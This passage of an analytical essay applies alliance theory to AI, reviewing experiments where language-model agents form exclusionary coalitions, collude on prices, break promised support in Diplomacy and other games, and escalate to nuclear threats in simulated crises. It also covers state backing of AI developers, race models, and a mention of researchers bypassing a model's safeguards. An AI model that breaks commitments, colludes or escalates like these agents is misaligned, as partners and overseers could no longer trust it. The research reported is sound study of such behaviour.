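Their first example of a rigid commitment is Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, designed to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if Soviet leaders could not order it. Once triggered, it would have left little chance to call off the launch. Their second is an American missile-defence system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it, which shows that keeping a person in charge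 doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch an error.

Hammond and colleagues also describe commitment races, in which actors bind themselves to incompatible positions. In the island story, the neighbour might install a device that attacks any soldiers who land, while the small state installs one that lands soldiers whenever a neighbouring ship approaches. Each hopes the other will see its commitment in time and give way.

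In a network of such devices, a few triggers could set off many others. Suppose ten states run devices that each have a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, and any alarm triggers all the rest. If the errors are independent, the chance that a false alarm starts a general war is almost 10 per cent a year. Automated systems might also leave governments only minutes to stop a crisis from spreading, whereas in July 1914 they had several weeks.

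Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions, designing systems that can renegotiate their commitments, and monitoring agents in ways that protect privacy. But some commitments are credible only because nobody can intervene. The worked example suggests this may be a smaller problem than it looks. If *g* is 0.1, officials could wrongly cancel about three-quarters of justified responses and the adversary would still not gain by attacking. This holds only if they cancel by mistake. A patron that would rather not fight will cancel every time, so its promise will again lack credibility. The power to cancel should therefore belong to people whose only task is to judge whether the alarm was false, and who don't answer to a government that wants to avoid fighting.

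### Whether anyone would use them

People may stop making promises that leave them open to exploitation. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who choose between an AI agent that can only cooperate and one that leaves them free to defect. Some people want to cooperate if they expect others to, while the rest are selfish. Everyone can recognise the restricted AI, which encourages the willing cooperators to trust its users. But selfish people exploit those users and earn more, so the share of willing cooperators shrinks over time, and eventually nobody uses the restricted AI.

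Ao and Wu then give the restriction a small chance of failing, which occasionally leaves its user free to defect. This makes the restricted AI more attractive, because others still trust it enough to cooperate. With their illustrative payoffs, people use the perfectly restricted AI only while willing cooperators make up more than 16.7 per cent of the population. A 10 per cent chance of failure lowers this threshold to about 15.5 per cent under their formula, but demand for the restricted AI still falls to zero in the long run. Uncertainty about which AI the other side is using makes demand disappear sooner.

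The result can change if people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses the unrestricted AI. In one equilibrium, everyone then adopts the restricted version and selfish people gain no advantage, but in others they still do. The model has no adversary and its restricted AI cooperates unconditionally, so it is only a loose guide to alliances. It still suggests that a patron should hesitate to bind itself to a protégé that remains free to provoke others, and that it might refuse to protect a protégé that won't accept limits on its own behaviour.

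### Deterrence is easier to automate than restraint

Verifiable promises would do more to ease the fear of abandonment than the fear of entrapment. They could make a patron's help against an attack more certain if the attack is open and hard to fake, the patron can't secretly change the code, and the protégé can stop the patron from withdrawing. An invasion across a recognised border might meet the first condition, but the sinking of a warship by an unseen attacker probably would not.

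A first-strike condition helps restrain a protégé mainly from open attacks, and only if the patron and protégé can't agree to waive it. Binding the protégé's own forces looks more promising. The 1954 notes gave Washington a say over Nationalist attacks, and a patron that supplies missiles could build in a similar rule that prevents them from firing first without the patron's consent. That would prevent some attacks without anyone having to assign blame afterwards. But the protégé could still land soldiers on an island or refuse every compromise, and the rule would not apply to weapons it had built itself.

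## Experiments with AI agents that form alliances

Experiments with language models show what existing systems do when they can help one another, promise help or withhold it, whereas theorems about readable programs show what promises between machines could achieve. The experiments reveal a fair amount about how AI agents form coalitions and break promises, but very little about whether protection makes an agent bolder.

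### A free favour that shut out a rival

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made three AI agents compete for time on one graphics processor. Agents A, B and C each started with $180 and had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. Processor time cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour for the next 24. The three jobs needed 30 hours in all, so they could not all finish at the low price. An agent could start a stage only if it had enough money and the whole stage fitted within one price period. It earned $500 for finishing its first stage.

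The queue began as A, B, C, and an agent that finished a stage went to the back. It could also "guarantee" one other agent, which moved that agent to the front. The guarantee was free in one version of the game and cost $80 in the other.

In four of six repeated trials, A used the guarantee after its first stage, each time for C. In some logs, A gave its reason as "Creating an ally" and planned to share the remaining cheap hours with C. In others, it noted that helping C would unsettle its competitors without changing its own profit. It saw no point in guaranteeing B, which was next in line anyway. C guaranteed A in four trials and B in the other two. In one log, C wrote that returning A's favour would "solidify a powerful alliance". Since A had helped C in only four trials, at least two of C's six guarantees can't have been repayment.

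The table compares the typical results with what the rules imply if nobody uses a guarantee.

| Guarantee | Order of work at the low price | Agents that finish both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | A, B, C | None |
| Free | A, C, A, C | A and C |
| $80 | A, C, A | A |

The free guarantee helped A and C a great deal. In the plain queue, each agent finishes its first stage, but only two cheap hours then remain, and no agent can afford the $600 that the second stage costs at the higher price. By taking turns, A and C used all 20 cheap hours and finished their jobs. B, which would otherwise have finished its first stage, got nothing done.

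When the guarantee cost $80, C still helped A finish, but A then had no work left and did not pay to help C, which is the closest the experiment comes to abandonment. Huang and colleagues report fewer cases of monopolization with the fee, but they count a case only if the favoured agents use up all 20 cheap hours. A and C had used 16, leaving four, and B's first stage needed six, so under the experiment's rules the fee seems to have done B little good.

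The experiment mainly measures coalition formation, because the guarantee gave an agent a better place in the queue rather than protection in a conflict. It also had only six trials. In the same paper's pricing experiment, sellers colluded in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none when told to value long-term returns, and in three when also given a patient persona. Chance or a small change of wording could therefore have affected how often A and C teamed up.

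### Contracts that agents negotiate

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies promises more directly. Two agents, Red and Blue, cross a small board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. Red starts with mostly red chips and Blue with mostly blue ones. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing. On 20 of the 80 boards, both agents could reach the goal alone, and on another 20 each needed the other's chips. On the remaining 40, only Red could reach it alone, rather like a patron with a weaker protégé.

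The agents could promise to supply the chips for a partner's later steps, but nothing forced them to keep the promise. Each of six models played against a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to keep 1 per cent of these promises, Llama Maverick 13 per cent, GPT-4.1 23 per cent, Qwen-3-235B 39 per cent, Llama Scout 53 per cent and Qwen-3-30B 94 per cent. These rates measure abandonment, though they count agents that had run out of the right chips along with agents that chose not to supply them.

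Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate one of three kinds of contract before their first move:

- A coded trading contract listed the squares that each agent would pay for. The game transferred the chips automatically, and an agent that could not pay scored zero.
- A trading contract in ordinary language covered the same kind of deal, but another language model read the negotiation at each turn and decided whether the agreement applied.
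- A points contract shared out up to 20 of the points that an agent earned by reaching the goal.

The coded trading contract raised the agents' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with the coded contract and 46 per cent with the ordinary-language contract.

The ordinary-language and coded trading contracts covered about the same number of squares, usually too few for both agents to finish, so the agents had to make further deals. They proposed fewer than half as many under the ordinary-language contract as under the coded one. When they rejected a deal, they cited the contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under the coded version. They seem to have relied on a promise that covered less than they needed. A protégé could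 make the same mistake with a vague treaty. This differs from emboldenment, because the agents made too few deals rather than taking risks that someone else would bear.

On boards where only Red could finish alone, the coded contract raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent and made no clear difference to Red's. A patron with no more to gain than Red would have little reason to sign. Red did better in negotiations over points, where take-it-or-leave-it offers earned it a net 7.4 points on average. This fits Snyder's view that the less dependent ally has more bargaining power. But the game has no adversary and neither agent can start a fight, so it can't measure entrapment or emboldenment.

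### Broken promises and changed sides

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. A unit usually needs support from other units to take defended territory, so players depend on one another's promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play France and used GPT-4o to compare France's promises with its next moves. The table shows the share of promises each model broke.

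| Model | Support for another player's units | Joint attack | Non-aggression | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 60% | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 74% | 62% | 34% | 25% |
| Kimi K2 | 72% | 62% | 49% | 30% |
| Mistral Small | 76% | 78% | 29% | 23% |

The broken support promises are the best measure of abandonment here. All four models broke them far more often than promises of neutrality or non-aggression, perhaps because players, like states, can keep the latter by doing nothing. Some of the broken support promises were probably mistakes, since language models often gave invalid support orders and the scoring counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The figures also come from only eight games per model.

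One result may reflect restraint between allies. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2 when players could not send messages, but its lead was too small to distinguish from chance when they could negotiate. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. Another possibility is that Kimi K2 gained more from negotiating.

A model's record in one game is a poor guide to its reliability in another. According to *When Agents Lie* (2026), GPT-5.2 broke its announced commitments in 96.7 per cent of trials of a game about choosing cheap or expensive meals, but in only 15.3 per cent of trials of another game, Weakest Link. Broken commitments do not always harm the partner. In the meal game, Llama agents broke theirs in 98.4 per cent of trials, mostly by announcing an expensive choice and then making a cheap one, which left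 the group better off.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) bears on realignment, the protégé's threat to change sides. Between 1 and 7 per cent of agents left their group without an invitation from another team, but a standing invitation raised this to between 24 and 80 per cent, depending on the model, even though their own group had not mistreated them. When agents watched their group mistreat another member, their stated attachment to the group fell by about half as much as the victim's. Patrons fear a similar effect when they desert an ally in front of others, but these agents saw their group attack a member rather than refuse to defend one.

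### Alliance choices in simulated crises

Language models readily seek allies if a simulation lets them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), for example, GPT-4 ran an invented country and responded to one neighbour's attack on another by forming an alliance with a third. This again shows only that models form alliances.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 100 alliance scenarios. Each question offered a choice between balancing, which means building up strength or joining others against a threat, and one alternative. The alternative was siding with the stronger power, leaving others to confront the threat, or seeking dominance. All seven models preferred balancing, at similar rates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most likely to recommend leaving the threat to others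 when advising China, Britain or Russia. This option is the closest to abandonment, but the scenarios tested which side a state should take, not whether a promise changed its behaviour. The other models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B and two versions of Llama 3.1, and newer systems have since overtaken them all.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the team's next benchmark, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It had less to do with alliances than the team's earlier work. The team left existing alliances out of the scenarios so that it could put different countries in the same situation, and the models had no option to consult an ally. The results therefore don't measure entrapment, abandonment or the emboldening of allies.

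In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In one scenario, backing down might lead a leader's allies to defect. Playing each other, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns, and GPT-5.2 and Claude went beyond the first use of tactical nuclear weapons. Two copies of GPT-5.2 never went further than nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one of them was slowly losing territory. The allies were only part of the background story, so the scenario tests a patron's concern for its reputation and not how a protégé behaves. Each pairing played only one game, which is too few to show how large that concern was.

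Payne also found that no model chose any of the eight available concessions in any of the 21 games, even when losing. This matters for restraint because a patron often restrains its protégé by persuading it to give something up, and a protégé run by one of these models might refuse. But a side that lost enough territory lost the game, which gave the models a reason to hold on that a protégé with a generous patron might not have.

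### The experiment that would test the dilemma

A direct test would give one agent the role of protégé and randomly vary what its patron promises. The payoffs come from the worked example, in which the protégé holds half the territory, worth 0.5. The protégé can concede some of it, keep what it has, demand more, land soldiers on an empty island or attack. In the simplest version, one fixed program plays the adversary and another delivers the patron's help exactly as promised.

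| Promise to the protégé | Value of starting a war | What a protégé that follows the payoffs should do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | Avoid attacking |
| A 40 per cent chance of help | 0.4 | Avoid attacking |
| Certain help, but only if the adversary attacks | 0.2 | Avoid attacking, but perhaps provoke the adversary |
| Certain help, however the war begins | 0.7 | Demand more, and attack if refused |

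If agents with a promise of support from an ally demand or provoke more than agents without one, the difference measures emboldenment. The island landing is included to detect provocation that stops short of an attack.

Researchers could then let an AI agent play the patron and decide whether to keep its promises. The share it broke would measure abandonment. To measure entrapment, they could remove the protégé's risky moves and see how much less often the patron fought. They could also test restraint by letting the patron send advice during the crisis.

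Language models are trained on many texts about alliances, so an agent might act boldly because those texts describe protected states as bold. Researchers can test for this by weakening the patron. If the patron's help added only 0.2 to the protégé's chance of winning, a war would be worth 0.4 even if help were certain, and the protégé should keep what it has. An agent that still became bolder would be responding to the idea of having a protector rather than to the payoffs. Researchers can also describe the same choices without words such as "ally" and "guarantee".

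The test would need many more runs than the queueing game. Detecting a rise in provocation from 20 to 30 per cent would take roughly 290 independent games for each kind of promise, by the usual statistical standards. Repeating each scenario matters because, in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark, a model gave the same answer five times in a row to only 43 per cent of escalation questions. The countries' names matter too, since models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Cost should not be a serious obstacle, because Duffy and colleagues could run a whole game of Diplomacy with small models for about a dollar.

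None of these studies ran such a test. Payne lists alliance dynamics and extended deterrence among subjects for future research, and notes that some of the research on that list has begun. The contract game already has two unequal partners, promises of help and a way to enforce them. To test the dilemma, it would also need an adversary that the weaker partner could provoke.

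## AI developers backed by their governments

Companies built the models that run the agents in these experiments, and governments now support some of those companies much as a patron supports a protégé. State backing is the money, legal protection or security that a government gives an AI developer, or that people expect it to give. This backing could embolden a developer as a promise of defence emboldens an ally. The developer may also fear that its government will abandon it, and the government may fear that the developer's conduct will draw it into a confrontation.

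The analogy with alliances fails on power, because a government can license a developer, inspect it, delay its products or take it over, which no patron can easily do to a sovereign ally. A developer also has more trouble changing sides than a state does, though the research group Forethought points out that data centres abroad improve AI companies' bargaining position with the US government. And a state can't stay out of an AI disaster that harms its own citizens the way a patron can stay out of its ally's war.

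### Who pays if something goes wrong

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is competing for a prize worth 10. If it works carefully, it wins with probability 0.4 and runs a 1 per cent risk of disaster. If it works fast, it wins with probability 0.6 and runs a 5 per cent risk. The developer loses 100 if there is a disaster. Working carefully is therefore worth 4 − 1 = 3 and working fast is worth 6 − 5 = 1, so the developer works carefully. The table shows what happens if the state absorbs part of the loss.

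| Share of the loss the state absorbs | Value of care to the developer | Value of speed to the developer | State's expected cost, given the developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 3.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 with care, 2.5 with speed |
| 75% | 3.75 | 4.75 | 3.75 |
| All | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The developer prefers care to speed until the state absorbs more than half of the loss. Beyond that point the developer chooses speed, which makes the loss five times as likely, and the state bears most of it. Care is still better for the two combined, with a total value of 3 compared with 1 for speed.

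A company can't lose more than it has. If this developer were worth only 20, a disaster would bankrupt it and leave the victims or the taxpayer to bear the other 80. The developer would then prefer speed even though nobody had promised it anything. A state that does nothing may therefore already be absorbing most of the loss.

Unlike most patrons, the state can fine the developer it backs for recklessness. When the state absorbs 80 per cent of the loss, working fast is worth 5 to the developer and working carefully 3.8, so a fine of more than 1.2 for working fast would make care the better choice again. This requires inspectors who can tell careful work from hasty work before anything goes wrong.

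### Contracts and shares

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to a federal court ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In August the company agreed to supply all three branches of government. The United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which hampers some of the American developers' rivals, though it may also have other purposes.

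By mid-2026 OpenAI was proposing to give the US government a 5 per cent stake in the company, worth about $42.6 billion, and wanted every leading American developer to do the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* reported that the talks had begun more than a year earlier but were still at an early stage, and that the plan might need an act of Congress. The administration already held a stake in the chipmaker Intel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, and a speaker in CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* said that it had announced plans for stakes in dozens of companies. Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House by early July, according to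 PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that a stake would give the government an interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Washington had delayed the release of GPT-5.6 only days before the proposal became public. In the example, the money alone would hardly sway the government. If the developer hurried, the state would gain an extra 0.1 on average from 5 per cent of the prize, but lose an extra 0.4 if it absorbed even a tenth of the disaster loss. The stake might matter more to OpenAI's lenders, who could read it as a sign that Washington would not let the company fail.

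### The dispute over a backstop

Lenders' expectations were already at issue in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" needed to finance data-centre chips. Critics attacked the remark online, and Friar recast it as a call for business and government each to play their part (Wheeler, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised "no federal bailout for AI" (Tom's Hardware, 2025). Officials then said that they were not considering a backstop (Bloomberg, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

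OpenAI had nevertheless asked for other help, including tax credits, loans, and grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct and finance industry for national defence. Senator Elizabeth Warren listed these requests in a letter to the White House, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. She suspected "a deliberate strategy" to entangle OpenAI with the government and the economy until the state had to rescue it.

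OpenAI's finances explain why Senator Elizabeth Warren worried. The company lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 and had committed to spending nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026). Her office also says the White House never answered her letter. If Warren is right about the strategy, it resembles Onea's classic entrapment.

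Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, rejects the comparison with banks and argues that no technology company is too big to fail. He has a point, since customers can lose their savings when a bank fails, while the customers of a failed AI developer could move to a competitor. But the damage also depends on who lent the developer money. US senator Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, warns that AI companies are borrowing through opaque arrangements from a shrinking group of lenders. He thinks the companies may be counting on a rescue like that of 2008 and wants Congress to rule one out.

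A promise not to rescue a company has the same weakness that Trager saw in conditional promises to allies, because the government decides again when the crisis comes. If a rescue would cost the public 50 and a collapse would cost it 80, the government will rescue the company whatever it said beforehand. Lenders who foresee this will lend at low interest rates from the start, which lets the company grow until its collapse really would cost 80. A law against bailouts would make a rescue slower and more embarrassing, but Congress could repeal it.

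### Savings banks and nuclear reactors

Other industries have had government protection for much longer. Public authorities guaranteed the debts of Germany's savings banks until 2005, when a settlement with the European Commission ended the guarantees for new borrowing. The banks then stopped lending to some of their riskiest borrowers and charged the remaining ones more, as one would expect if the guarantees had encouraged careless lending.

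A guarantee of this kind works partly through creditors, who have little reason to ask what a guaranteed bank does with their money. A federal backstop would similarly give OpenAI's lenders less reason to ask whether its data centres will ever pay for themselves. The German case is a weaker guide to safety, because a bank makes thousands of loans and soon learns which kinds go bad, while a developer might cut corners for years before its first disaster.

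Nuclear power is closer in that respect. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has limited what American reactor operators must pay after an accident. As in the loss-sharing example, this should make them less careful. But operators must also carry insurance and pay into a common fund if the damage from an accident at any reactor exceeds its operator's insurance, so each has a reason to worry about the others' standards. Federal inspectors can also shut down a plant. Because the limit has covered the industry almost from the beginning, there is no good comparison group of American reactors without it, and the industry's record can't show the limit's separate effect. A cap on AI developers' liability without comparable inspection would copy only the part of the system that weakens the incentive to be careful.

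### How backing might allow caution

A government guarantee of a developer's data-centre debt covers business failure but not harm caused by the technology. It may lead the developer to build too much, but it could also improve safety by softening the consequences of losing to competitors, which create much of the pressure to hurry.

Suppose the state promises contracts worth 5 to a developer that loses the race. Winning is now worth only 5 more than losing, so the extra 0.2 chance of winning from speed is worth 1 instead of 2. The developer then prefers care until the state absorbs three-quarters of the disaster loss, rather than half. If the state instead threatens to desert the loser, so that losing would also cost the developer existing contracts worth 5, the developer prefers speed once the state absorbs only a quarter of the loss. A government that wants its developers to be careful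 should therefore not threaten to drop whichever one falls behind.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented an early model of a race between AI developers, well before developers were negotiating with governments over shares and guarantees. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between teams, so when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

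If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of µ / (*e* × *n*), capped at 1. Suppose a team with safety level *s* cuts it slightly. Its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The formula gives the safety level at which the gain and loss are equal.

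The table shows the risk of disaster that the model's formulas imply when µ is 1. At this value, abandoning all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

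In the model, more teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. Ignorance makes it safer, a result that surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or *e*. Higher values of µ lower the risk, since a team then gains less by cutting corners. The model also has a single finish line, whereas AI companies have so far kept competing after each new release.

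The last column contains the best argument for state backing. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader wins and sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, because the second team would then gain nothing by cutting its own precautions to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If state support doubled the lead to 0.6, the risk would fall to 40 per cent, but the same support for the second team from another state would bring the lead back to 0.3. National rivalry may also raise *e*, because a government is likely to mind a foreign victory more than a company minds losing to a domestic competitor.

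### States that race each other

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the wartime Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine a race for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. People who argue for racing usually assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would defeat its own purpose.

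If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have good reason to attack a rival's data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. A country that didn't understand the stakes wouldn't attack, but then there would be no reason to race against it. Secrecy might prevent an attack, though projects of this size are hard to hide. A country might also hold off because it expected to win the race, but the race would then have to be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

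A project that escaped attack would still be dangerous. An AI could gain a decisive advantage over every rival only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and its makers would be most likely to lose control of it during such rapid growth. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over their own country as over its enemies.

This complicates the argument for backing a leader. In the racing model, a long lead lets a developer be cautious. Katzke and Futerman argue that a long lead makes an attack more likely, much as Benson and Smith expect a state to strike before its enemy's new alliance takes effect. If both claims are right, a government can't make its developer safe just by extending its lead.

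Katzke and Futerman think states can avoid the race because it is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table reverses the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. They therefore believe inspections would not have to be perfect.

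The threshold depends strongly on how much a state values winning alone. If racing alone were worth 9.5, a state would have to think its rival at least two-thirds likely to hold back before it would do the same. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who trust their own developer to control a superintelligence will set that value high, and a developer seeking government money has an interest in earning that trust.

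### Anthropic's conflict with the US government

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that the people who wrote existing law had not foreseen the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected that no supplier should be able to veto military operations.

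On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. An alliance patron can threaten to abandon a protégé, but it can rarely also threaten to force the protégé to serve it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Washington had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). But on 4 March a senior Pentagon official was still sending Anthropic contract language and writing that the two sides were "very close", and in April the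 White House discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. The government evidently found it harder to do without its protégé than to punish it.

The courts have disagreed about the case. In August the Northern District of California ruled that the February and March measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. The judge found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. A Pentagon official responded that the designation still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

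In September a divided D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two courts also applied different laws, as the one in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers a risk from "any person". Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court probably will.

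The government both abandoned and coerced its protégé here, but it wanted fewer limits than the developer did, so it was not trying to restrain a reckless protégé. The government also feared abandonment, because an army that relies on a supplier's software needs to know it will work in the middle of an operation. That fear would justify buying from someone else, but it is harder to see how it justified forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

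Hegseth could risk the threat partly because, as he told Anthropic, other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Those suppliers have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses. Anthropic warns in its petition that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they turn down Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The trade association CCIA takes a similar view in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which criticises the uncertainty the ruling creates for contractors. Some developers may respond by setting fewer limits on how governments use their models. Others may reduce their dependence on the government, as protégés do when they doubt a patron.

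### States drawn in by a company

The opposite danger is that a developer's conduct will draw its state into a confrontation. This is easier to illustrate from the age of empire than from the AI industry. In December 1895 Leander Starr Jameson, an administrator for Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company, led several hundred armed men into the Transvaal, a Boer republic, hoping to set off an uprising. The company held a royal charter, so foreigners believed Britain was behind the raid. It failed within days. The German emperor congratulated the Transvaal's president, and relations between Britain and Germany suffered. Historians still argue about how much the British colonial secretary knew beforehand, so this, like Germany's case in 1914, may not have been entrapment.

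An AI developer could draw its government into a conflict without armed men of its own. If Katzke and Futerman are right about preventive attacks, training a sufficiently powerful model might be enough to provoke one, and a rival state would have little reason to distinguish between the company and a government that owned shares in it. This would count as entrapment only if the government would have preferred the developer not to train the model, which it could hardly claim if it had paid for the data centres.

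Governments have far more legal power over a developer than a patron has over an ally, but they need to use it in time. British officials ordered Jameson to turn back while he was on the road, and he ignored them. Officials who learn of a training run only when a rival state protests will be in a similar position.

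## Countries that depend on another country's AI

Most governments have no frontier AI developer to back, restrain or take over. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment counts 193 countries in this position. They depend on American and Chinese companies, and on the two governments that can give those companies orders. Most proposals for dealing with this dependence are for middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which have something to bargain with but can't match either superpower.

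For such a country, abandonment means losing access to models, chips or military protection. Entrapment means being drawn into its patron's rivalry with the other superpower, perhaps because it hosts a data centre that the rival wants to disable. This kind of entrapment is closest to what Onea calls reverse entrapment, in which the stronger partner pulls in the weaker.

### Who received the restricted models

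In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company would not sell it openly. About 50 organisations received it to repair important systems. According to Leicht, the first list included no foreign firms or governments, and the US government objected when Anthropic wanted to add more users. However, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute received the model for testing. OpenAI also restricted its cybersecurity model, but decided to give the European Commission access.

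| Date in 2026 | Decision | Position of users outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations | The new group covers more than 15 countries |
| 12 June | Washington bars foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody anywhere can use either model |
| 26 June | Washington lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions | Foreign organisations wait |
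| 30 June | Washington lifts the controls | Fable 5 returns worldwide the next day, while talks continue on Mythos 5 for partners abroad |

The countries added on 2 June were friendly to the United States and included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The US government's letter ten days later gave no details of the government's security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

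The cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Washington may also have acted because Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials linked to China, according to a Wired report that Tom Reed cited in an interview with Leicht for 80,000 Hours. Anthropic's account doesn't mention this.

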